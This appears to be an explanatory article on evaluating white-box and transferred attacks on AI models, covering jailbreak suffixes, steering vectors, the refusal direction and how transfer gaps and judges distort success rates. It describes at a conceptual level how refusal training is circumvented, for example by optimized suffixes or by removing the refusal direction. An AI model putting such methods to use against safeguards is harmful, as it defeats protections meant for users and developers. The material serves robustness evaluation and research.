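# White-Box Attacks and Transferred Attacks on AI Models

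## What the two kinds of attack are and how they are compared

An attack on an AI model is an input, or an interference with the model's inner workings, designed to make the model do what its developer tried to prevent. Researchers classify attacks by which model the attacker used to develop them. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the parameters, gradients or activations of the target model, the model whose behaviour the attacker wants to change. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the attack on a surrogate model, a different model whose internals the attacker can access, and then uses the result on the target.

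Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the parameters secret, so an outsider who wants to use gradients has to compute them on a surrogate model. Safety evaluators who lack access to the target's parameters may likewise test a proxy model and draw conclusions about the target from the results. How well those conclusions hold depends partly on how much effectiveness an attack loses when transferred to another model, which is harder to measure than it seems.

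### Layers, activations, gradients and refusal training

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights are the model's parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The intermediate lists that the model computes for a particular input are its activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

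Developers train a network using gradients. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and use the same method to calculate how the loss would change with a small change in the input. This takes little compute, but the calculation runs backwards through every layer, so the attacker needs the parameters.

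A language model trained only on internet text does not reliably follow instructions and readily reproduces the worst of that text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks written as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback steers it towards outputs that human raters prefer. Part of this process, called refusal training, teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and most attacks on chat models are designed to get around this training.

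### Adversarial examples, jailbreak suffixes and steering vectors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for images, which adds to the picture the pattern

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

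where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. The recipe moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. In their best-known illustration $\epsilon$ was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records the result: a picture of a panda that the classifier labels a gibbon. No single pixel matters much. There are a great many of them, though, and each small change pushes the loss the same way.

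A jailbreak suffix is a string, found by optimization, that is added to the end of a request to make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made the method widely known. Suppose a museum has trained its chatbot to discuss only the collection. The chatbot declines when a visitor asks for a pancake recipe, but gives one when the visitor adds twenty meaningless tokens to the question. Finding those tokens is harder than altering a picture because there are no intermediate values between tokens. The attacker cannot follow the gradient in small steps and can only use it to suggest which tokens to try.

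A steering vector leaves the input alone. It is a vector added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, one professing to talk about weddings constantly and the other denying it. They recorded the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at one layer, and then changed the activations $h$ that the model computed at that layer for an unrelated text:

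$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the steering. Given the start of a sentence about going up to a friend, the steered model continued with text about a wedding. The procedure uses no gradients, only recorded activations and a subtraction. Later methods average the difference over many pairs of examples, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

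For refusal, the vector that researchers use most is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced. It is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, at a given layer $l$:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(l)}_{\text{harmful},\,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a^{(l)}_{\text{harmless},\,j}$$

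Arditi and colleagues computed this difference from 128 prompts of each sort, at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They then kept the single vector that best controlled refusal while disturbing other behaviour least. When they added it to the activations of a small chat model and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction suppresses refusal. Later papers use nearly the same definition. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the activation at the final token. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 prompts of each sort and scales the result to length one. Scaling keeps the direction but discards the distance between the two means,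 so two studies that both add "the refusal direction" may be adding vectors of different lengths.

### Computing an attack and delivering it

Computing an attack can require quite different access from delivering it. A jailbreak suffix is computed from a model's internals, but it is text, so anyone who can type into a chat window can send it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests defences against attackers who cannot see inside the target, but it includes prompts computed with a surrogate's gradients because such attackers could still use them.

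Using a steering vector, by contrast, requires writing into the target's activations while the target is running, even if the vector came from another model. A transferred steering vector therefore cannot be used to attack a model behind a commercial interface, but it can show whether two models represent a concept such as refusal in a similar way. A soft prompt, a sequence of optimized vectors fed to a language model in place of the vectors of real words, cannot be used through such an interface either, because a text box accepts only real tokens.

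| Attack | Route | Needed to compute it | Needed to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example or jailbreak suffix | White-box | The target's parameters and gradients | Permission to send the target an input |
| Adversarial example or jailbreak suffix | Transferred | A surrogate's parameters and gradients | Permission to send the target an input |
| Adversarial example or jailbreak prompt | Query-only | The target's answers to many trial inputs | Permission to send the target an input |
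| Steering vector | White-box | The target's activations | Write access to the target's activations |
| Steering vector | Transferred | A surrogate's activations | Write access to the target's activations |

A query-only attack requires no access to any model's internals. The attacker sends trial inputs to the target, reads its answers and adjusts the inputs. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) strictly distinguish this from transfer, computing their transferred attacks without querying the target. Much of the literature calls both methods "black-box", so readers can't tell from the label alone which one a study used.

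The term "grey-box" is used even less consistently. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), it means that the attacker sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities that the target assigns to tokens, but not parameters or gradients. In *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study of face recognition, a grey-box attacker has full access to the undefended model and lacks only the defence. It is clearer to state the attacker's access to each model separately, as *One Leak Away* (2025) does in a table with one column for the target and another for the source model. This format can also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker has had no access to the target but holds the public model that the developer fine-tuned to make it.

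Surrogate and target are roles and not types of model. Shapira and colleagues used the same seven face-recognition models in both.

### Attack success rate, transfer gap and transfer ratio

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. For a single suffix, Ball and colleagues divide the number of prompts on which it worked by the number on which they tried it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates count goals, not individual tries. A goal is one harmful request, and it may count as achieved if any of several tries succeeds. An "attempt" then means one request and all its permitted tries, and the number of tries has to appear beside the rate.

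Write $W$ for the white-box success rate on a target and $T$ for the transferred success rate on the same target, under the same limits and judge. Then

$$\text{transfer gap} = W - T, \qquad \text{transfer ratio} = \frac{T}{W}$$

In this invented example, an evaluator has 200 requests that a target refuses. Suffixes computed on the target itself succeed on 120 of them, so $W$ is 60%. Suffixes computed on a surrogate succeed on 45, so $T$ is 22.5%. The transfer gap is 37.5 percentage points and the transfer ratio is 0.375. On a second target with better refusal training, white-box suffixes succeed on 40 requests (20%) and transferred ones on 15 (7.5%). The gap is only 12.5 points, but the ratio is still 0.375. The surrogate is an equally good stand-in for both targets, in the sense that transferred attacks reach the same fraction of the white-box success rate. The second target's gap is smaller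 because its white-box success rate is lower.

The gap is more useful for estimating how much risk a surrogate-based test would miss, and the ratio for judging how well the surrogate represents the target. The ratio becomes unreliable when $W$ is small. If white-box attacks succeed on four requests out of 200 and transferred ones on two, the ratio of 0.5 is based on only two successful transfers.

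The attack's success rate on the surrogate cannot replace $W$ in the transfer ratio. If the suffixes in the first example had worked on 90% of requests to the surrogate, dividing 22.5 by 90 would give 0.25. This figure measures how much of the attack's success carried over from the surrogate to the target, but not how vulnerable the target is to direct attack.

### Why a white-box attack should win, and why it sometimes loses

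Fix one request and consider all the inputs that the rules allow, for instance every suffix of up to twenty tokens. Call this set $A$, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the target gives the unwanted output on input $x$. A transferred attack supplies some input $x_T$ from $A$. The best possible white-box attack supplies the input in $A$ with the highest $s(x)$, and so

$$\max_{x \in A} s(x) \;\geq\; s(x_T)$$

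The inequality holds for every request and therefore for the average over requests. If the rules require one suffix for all requests, the same argument applies directly to the average. It also applies to steering vectors, with permitted vectors in place of permitted inputs. In practice, someone who holds the target's parameters can usually obtain the surrogate too, compute the transferred attack, and keep it if they find nothing better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes the same point about access, describing the black-box setting as a strict subset of the white-box one.

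The argument concerns the best attack that exists, but an experiment measures only the best attack that a particular program found in a limited time, which may be weaker. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried the strongest text attacks of the time on test cases where brute force had already shown that an adversarial input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. The two attacks they tried on Vicuna, an open chat model with refusal training, succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% on the older GPT-2, which had no refusal training. Given the brute-force results, the low figure for Vicuna is mainly evidence that the attacks were weak, rather than that refusal training works against optimized inputs.

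A negative transfer gap, where the transferred attack succeeds more often than the white-box one, suggests a problem with the white-box search. The cause may be gradient masking, a defect of some defences that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust, or a mistake in running the attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. They recommend checking that doubling the number of search steps does not raise the success rate, since a rise means the search had not finished. They also recommend checking that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones, and comparing the results example by example, because an average can hide inputs on which only the transferred attack worked.

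A weak white-box search distorts the comparison even when the measured gap is positive. For any given transferred attack, a perfect white-box search would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one and a ratio no higher than the measured one, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. A surrogate can therefore look like an excellent stand-in for the target only because the white-box search on the target was weak.

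### Conditions of a fair comparison

A transfer gap is meaningful only if the white-box and transferred attacks were run under the same conditions. The six most important conditions are the permitted change, the computing effort, the number of attempts, the prompts, the sampling settings and the judge.

The permitted change is the set $A$ in the argument above. For images, it is commonly a cap on how much any pixel's value may change. Awad and colleagues allowed a change of up to 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and a transferred attack with that allowance should not be compared with a white-box attack limited to 8. For suffixes, the cap is a number of tokens. For steering vectors, it is the strength of the vector and the layers it is applied to.

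Computing effort covers the search steps, the candidates per step, any helper models and tuning. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that success rates vary substantially with an attack's internal settings, and that papers often test an existing attack in only one configuration. If a team tunes its transferred attack for weeks and runs the white-box attack on default settings, the gap in success rates will mostly reflect the difference in tuning.

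The number of attempts can swamp everything else. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

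The two attacks must be compared at the same number of tries, but the number chosen also changes the transfer ratio. In another invented example, a white-box attack succeeds on 20% of single tries and a transferred one on 2%, at the same rate for every request, so the transfer ratio is 0.1. With 50 independent tries each, the white-box rate is practically 100% and the transferred rate about 64%, so the ratio rises to 0.64 even though the models are the same. Evaluators should therefore report the rates at several values of $K$, with unaltered requests given the same number of tries as a baseline. Sending a target fifty different suffixes from a surrogate also counts as fifty tries.

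Both attacks should be tested on the same prompts, and the target should refuse those prompts when nobody is attacking. Ball and colleagues distinguish transfer between models from transfer between prompts on one model, where a suffix optimized for one request also works for another. If the white-box suffixes were tailored to each request and the transferred ones were general-purpose, the gap in success rates reflects both kinds of transfer. The number of prompts also matters, because a measured success rate of 50% on 50 prompts has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 prompts and prudently made no claim of statistical significance.

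Sampling settings such as temperature control how random the target's replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and found that the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, also affects success rates. Arditi and colleagues found that one white-box attack on Llama-2 7B succeeded 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Someone who holds the parameters can leave out the system prompt, but a user of a hosted model generally cannot. If an evaluator omits it for the white-box attack and keeps it for the transferred one, the resulting gap in success rates will have little to do with gradients.

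The method used to judge success can distort the comparison the most. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for a family of translation-based attacks when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a language model rated whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the three models, they read the selected replies themselves and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

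Using the same judge on both sides does not remove the problem. If a judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly passes a share $f$ of failures, then a true success rate $\alpha$ will appear on average as

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use to show how two equally safe systems can receive different scores. It has a consequence for transfer. Take the first invented target, with true rates of 60% and 22.5%, and a judge with $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%. The white-box rate appears as 66% and the transferred rate as 43.5%. The gap shrinks from 37.5 points to 22.5, and the ratio climbs from 0.375 to 0.66. A lenient judge makes attacks look more transferable than they are, and it does so even when it treats both attacks alike. Often it will not, since meaningless suffixes can produce rambling replies that some judges mistake for compliance.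 The remedy is to check a sample of verdicts by hand, separately for each attack and each target. Ball and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings and found 98.65% agreement, but an overall figure like that can still conceal a judge that errs more on one kind of attack than on another.

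## Mathematical arguments about when an attack carries over

Success rates measure how often transferred attacks work but don't explain why. Most of the mathematics deals with a simpler quantity, how much an attack raises the target's loss. If the change to the input is small enough, this increase depends on the target's gradient and the direction of the surrogate's gradient.

### The angle between two gradients

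Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the relationship for classifiers. Write $\ell(x)$ for the target's loss on an input $x$, $g$ for the target's gradient at $x$, and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's gradient at the same input. For a small change $\delta$, the loss follows almost a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

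Suppose the attacker may move the input a distance $\epsilon$ in any direction. With only the surrogate to go by, the best guess is the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises fastest, $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat g/\lVert \hat g\rVert$. The target's loss then rises by

$$\delta \cdot g = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker moves along $g$ itself, so the angle is zero and the loss rises by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. Dividing the transferred rise by the white-box rise leaves $\cos\theta$.

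If the surrogate's and target's gradients are about 78 degrees apart, $\cos\theta = 0.2$. If a white-box step then raises the target's loss by 0.5, a transferred step of the same length raises it by 0.1, and would have to be five times as long to do equal damage. The size of the surrogate's gradient affects neither result. The size of the target's gradient scales both equally, so both attacks do less damage to a target with small gradients, but the ratio between them stays the same.

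This is a ratio of loss increases, which can differ widely from the ratio of success rates $T/W$ because a classifier changes its answer only when the loss passes some threshold. In the example, if a rise of 0.05 were enough to change the answer on every image, both attacks would always succeed and $T/W$ would be 1. If every image needed a rise of 0.3, only the white-box attack would succeed and $T/W$ would be 0. The cosine is therefore better suited to ranking surrogates for a given target than to predicting a success rate.

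A per-pixel limit changes the formula. The best white-box step now moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of $g$, as in the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A transferred step uses the signs of $\hat g$, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|} = 2a - 1$$

Here $a$ is the share of the target's total gradient, counted by absolute size, that lies on pixels where the two signs agree. A ratio of 0.2 requires agreement on 60% of it. The surrogate's gradient must have the right sign on the pixels where the target's gradient is large, but the relative sizes of its own entries no longer matter. The two measures can even have opposite signs. For a three-pixel image with target gradient (3, 1, 1) and surrogate gradient (1, −5, −5), the cosine is about −0.3, so a step along the surrogate's gradient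 would lower the target's loss, yet the sign step raises it with a ratio of 0.2.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples (2018)* tested the effect of the cosine directly, using 16 pairs of small digit classifiers. Training pushed the two models' input gradients toward parallel in half the pairs and toward perpendicular in the other half. The median transfer success was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. Because the experimenters manipulated the angle, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. Exactly perpendicular gradients should give no first-order transfer, so the remaining 17% suggests that the angles fell short of 90 degrees or that the steps were too long for the straight-line approximation.

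### Small angles and long steps

Evidence from larger models supports the second possibility. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value, so the gradients were related, but weakly. By the first-order rule, a transferred step should achieve between 1% and 4% of the white-box rise in loss.

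The results fit the mathematical argument when distortions were small. When the average change was between 1.2 and 1.6 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the altered images always fooled the model they were computed on, while the other models still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. At an average change of about 23, the same method cut the other models' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Random noise reduced accuracy far less, so the images had not simply become too degraded to recognize.

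The cosine rule fails at the larger distortion because the target's gradient changes as the perturbation grows. The second-order term, which comes from the curvature of the loss, grows with $\epsilon^2$, while the first-order term grows with $\epsilon$. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.02, the first-order term of a transferred attack is one-fiftieth of the white-box one, so the second-order term can exceed it at a much smaller $\epsilon$ than in a white-box attack.

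Jailbreak suffixes fit the small-step assumption even less well, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. The formula above therefore gives no guarantee about how replacing a token will affect either model. Ball and colleagues observed that suffix transfer was well established empirically but still lacked a rigorous analysis.

### Why two models should share weaknesses

The cosine measures how well two models' gradients agree at one input. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement between separately trained models to linearity. A linear model has the same gradient direction at every input, set by its weights. Two linear models that learn the same task well should have similar weights, even when trained on different samples of the data, because otherwise they would not generalize. If neural networks behave almost linearly, their gradients should be similar for the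 same reason, and a shared attack direction should keep working far from the original input.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and the simpler classifier were both wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. Random blind spots would be unlikely to produce this much agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

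Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend where one region meets the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random direction, and concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption was false. This finding rules out the idea that an image and its adversarial version sit in one linear region. It weakens the argument about transfer less, since a function can bend slightly in many places and remain close to a straight line overall.

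Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many different directions would serve an attacker. Suppose an attack needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the greatest possible first-order rise in loss. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that each achieve it is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

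With $\alpha = 0.2$ there are 25 such directions. An attack that seems poorly aligned with the target's gradient can therefore be one of many that work, provided that a modest change is enough to fool the target. Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected digit classifiers and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, then the usual design for images, the figures were 15 and 2. The number of shared directions evidently varies widely between pairs of models.

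They also measured how far an image could move before a model changed its answer. In the attack direction, the surrogate's decision boundary lay 1.64 units from the image on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 units from the surrogate's. The attack moved the image 5 units, far enough to cross both. After adversarial training of the target, which teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly, the distance between the boundaries grew to 0.63 units, still small enough for the attack to cross both. Close boundaries would also explain the ImageNet results, where long steps transferred even though the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

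Tramèr and colleagues then proved a sufficient condition for transfer that requires no surrogate gradient. The attack shifts an input along the difference between the average images of two classes. It fools a target on at least some inputs if the target's internal features preserve the direction of the shift well enough and its final weights line up with the difference between the classes. In a test of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, whose features did not meet the condition, fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

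They also gave a counterexample showing that high accuracy and weak robustness in both models do not guarantee transfer. They altered two central pixels in every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two types of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to attack directly, but attacks on one did not affect the other.

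Demontis and colleagues put more weight on the complexity of the models, meaning how closely they can fit their training data. A complex surrogate tends to have a jagged loss surface that changes with the training sample, so an attack may reach a local optimum that exists only in that surrogate. Simpler surrogates vary less, and on a handwritten-digit task attacks computed on them transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. As targets, the simpler models were harder to attack than complex models of the same type because their gradients were smaller. Transfer between two models therefore need not be symmetric, because swapping the surrogate and target can change the size of the target's gradient even though the cosine between the two models' gradients stays the same.

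Across pairs of models, gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the derivation predicts. Measuring alignment doesn't require running an attack, but it requires the target's gradients, which an outside attacker does not have. In some tests of poisoning, where the attacker corrupts training data, the ratio exceeded one. Demontis and colleagues attributed this to smoother surrogates leading the search to better solutions, which is another example of a white-box search that did not find the best attack.

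Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the common cause in the data. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, and consider two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

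A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people barely notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage models from using such features. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, and an attack that reverses them in one model will reverse them in the other.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this by training a model on images that all looked mislabelled to a person. They altered each image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. When the wrong classes were random, a new model trained on these images scored 63.3% on the normal test images of CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes. It still scored 43.7% when each true class always received the same wrong label, which made the visible content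 of the training images misleading. The perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second kind of set. Attacks from the original classifier transferred more often to the designs that learned more from this set. The result fits the hypothesis that transfer depends on shared features, though five designs is a small sample. Shared features cannot explain every adversarial example, since Ilyas and colleagues cite some by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also disputes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that both rest on the same underlying patterns. If so, the patterns that different models share may be less alien to people than the perturbations look.

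### Attacks on activations

These arguments all concern inputs, which both models receive in the same form. A steering vector instead acts on activations, and two models can represent the same information in entirely different coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of this difference by comparing two networks that give the same output for every input.

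The surrogate turns an input into $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and combines them with weights $w$ into a single output:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Now choose an invertible matrix $Q$, one whose effect a second matrix $Q^{-1}$ exactly undoes. Build the target from transformed activations and correspondingly transformed weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The two transformations cancel:

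$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has altered. If adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the surrogate's output, it changes the target's output by the same amount, so input attacks transfer perfectly for any $Q$.

An attack on the activations adds a vector $\delta$ after the network has computed $\phi(x)$. The surrogate's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. When the attacker adds the same vector to the target's activations, the output changes by

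$$\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$$

The effects are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, which means that the change of coordinates leaves the output weights unchanged. An arbitrary invertible matrix usually does not do this, although a particular $\delta$ can still have the same effect on both networks by coincidence.

For a vector of length $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice on the surrogate is $\delta = \epsilon w / \lVert w\rVert$. The ratio of the target's harm to the surrogate's is then

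$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If $Q$ only rotates or reflects, $R$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\tilde w$. These are the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the activations, so the cosine rule also applies inside the network. The denominator of $R$ is the harm to the surrogate. For rotations and reflections, this equals the white-box harm to the target because $w$ and $\tilde w$ have the same length, but the two harms may differ for other matrices.

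Gupta and colleagues next let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. $R$ then behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one in $H$ dimensions. Its average is zero, and half the time it is negative, in which case the attack pushes the target the wrong way. Its typical size and the chance of a large value are

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

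Several of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter language models in the experiments have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With that many activations, the expected magnitude of $R$ is about 0.012. The attacker would typically need a vector about 80 times as long to do the same harm, and would still have an even chance of pushing in the wrong direction. The chance that the magnitude of $R$ reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion.

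The average magnitude of harm falls as one over the square root of the dimension, while the chance of a much larger harm falls exponentially. Gupta and colleagues introduce the result by writing that the magnitude itself falls exponentially, but their formulas give that rate only for the chance of a much larger harm. With 16,384 activations instead of 4,096, the average would halve to about 0.006, and the bound on the chance of reaching 0.1 would drop below 1 in $10^{35}$.

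### Translating the vector

The failure in this proof comes from applying a vector in the wrong coordinates, and the same algebra supplies the remedy. Add $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the target's activations in place of $\delta$, and the output changes by

$$\tilde w \cdot Q^{-1}\delta = w \cdot QQ^{-1}\delta = w \cdot \delta$$

which is the full effect on the surrogate. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so the translated attack also stays within the original limit. A matrix that stretches some directions may lengthen the vector, and a fair comparison has to take account of that.

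Learned maps between models are estimates of $Q^{-1}$. Researchers run both models on the same inputs, record the activations, and fit the matrix that best turns the surrogate's activations into the target's. If each recording contains 4,096 activations, the inputs must produce at least 4,096 linearly independent recordings to determine the matrix completely. With fewer, the map is arbitrary in some directions, and a steering vector that points in one of them could be mapped incorrectly even if the map fits the recorded data perfectly.

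In this idealized setting, an attacker doesn't need the map to translate a vector made by subtracting averages, such as the refusal direction. If the surrogate's mean difference is $r$, the target's mean difference on the same prompts is $Q^{-1}r$, which is exactly the translated vector. The attacker can therefore compute it directly from the target's activations, although this makes the attack a white-box one.

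### Identical functions, random rotations and newer bounds

No two independently trained models compute exactly the same function. The perfect transfer of input attacks survives small differences, but only under a demanding condition. Suppose the outputs of $f$ and $\tilde f$ differ by at most $\eta$ on every input that the attack may use. Then

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) - \tilde f(x) \;\geq\; f(x+\delta) - f(x) - 2\eta$$

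so a transferred attack loses at most $2\eta$ of its effect. Agreement on ordinary test images does not establish this, because the altered inputs must be included. In the example of Tramèr and colleagues with the two central pixels, both models could classify normal images well and still react quite differently to attacks.

Gupta and colleagues use the contrast between inputs and activations to explain why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models that process both images and text. They argue that images act on the language model inside these systems much as activation changes do. However, an image is still an input that both complete systems receive, so if the systems computed identical functions, the theorem would make the image attack transfer perfectly. The failures must therefore reflect differences in how the systems respond to images, and applying the theorem to these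 failures relies on an analogy that needs its own experimental support.

Random rotations are also an extreme assumption. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Networks may also differ by much less. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point begin with identical coordinates, and soft prompts did transfer between such models in the group's experiments. The figure of 0.012 is best read as what to expect when nothing aligns the two sets of coordinates.

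Two bounds from 2025 drop the requirement that the models be identical. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, bound the probability that both models classify an input correctly and both misclassify its altered version. For a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_F}{D_F} + \frac{\xi_G}{D_G}, \qquad D = m - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2$$

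For each model, $\xi$ is the average loss on ordinary data, and $m$ is the smallest loss for any wrong label. $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the model's gradient, and $\sigma$ measures the model's greatest curvature. $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. The last term of $D$ accounts for the curvature that the first-order calculation leaves out.

As an invented example, let $\xi = 0.05$, $m = 3$, $\epsilon B = 0.5$ and $\sigma\epsilon^2 = 0.5$ for both models. The bound is 6.7% with perfectly aligned gradients and 6.1% with $S = 0$, so alignment hardly matters here. Doubling $\epsilon$ makes $D$ negative and the bound no longer applies, so it doesn't cover the long steps of the ImageNet experiments. The formula is also in tension with Zimmer and Karame's conclusion that targets with more curvature resist transfer better, because raising $\sigma$ alone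 makes $D$ smaller and the bound higher. Their conclusion depends on a further claim, for which they offer experimental evidence, that the training settings that make a target less smooth also make its gradients less like the surrogate's.

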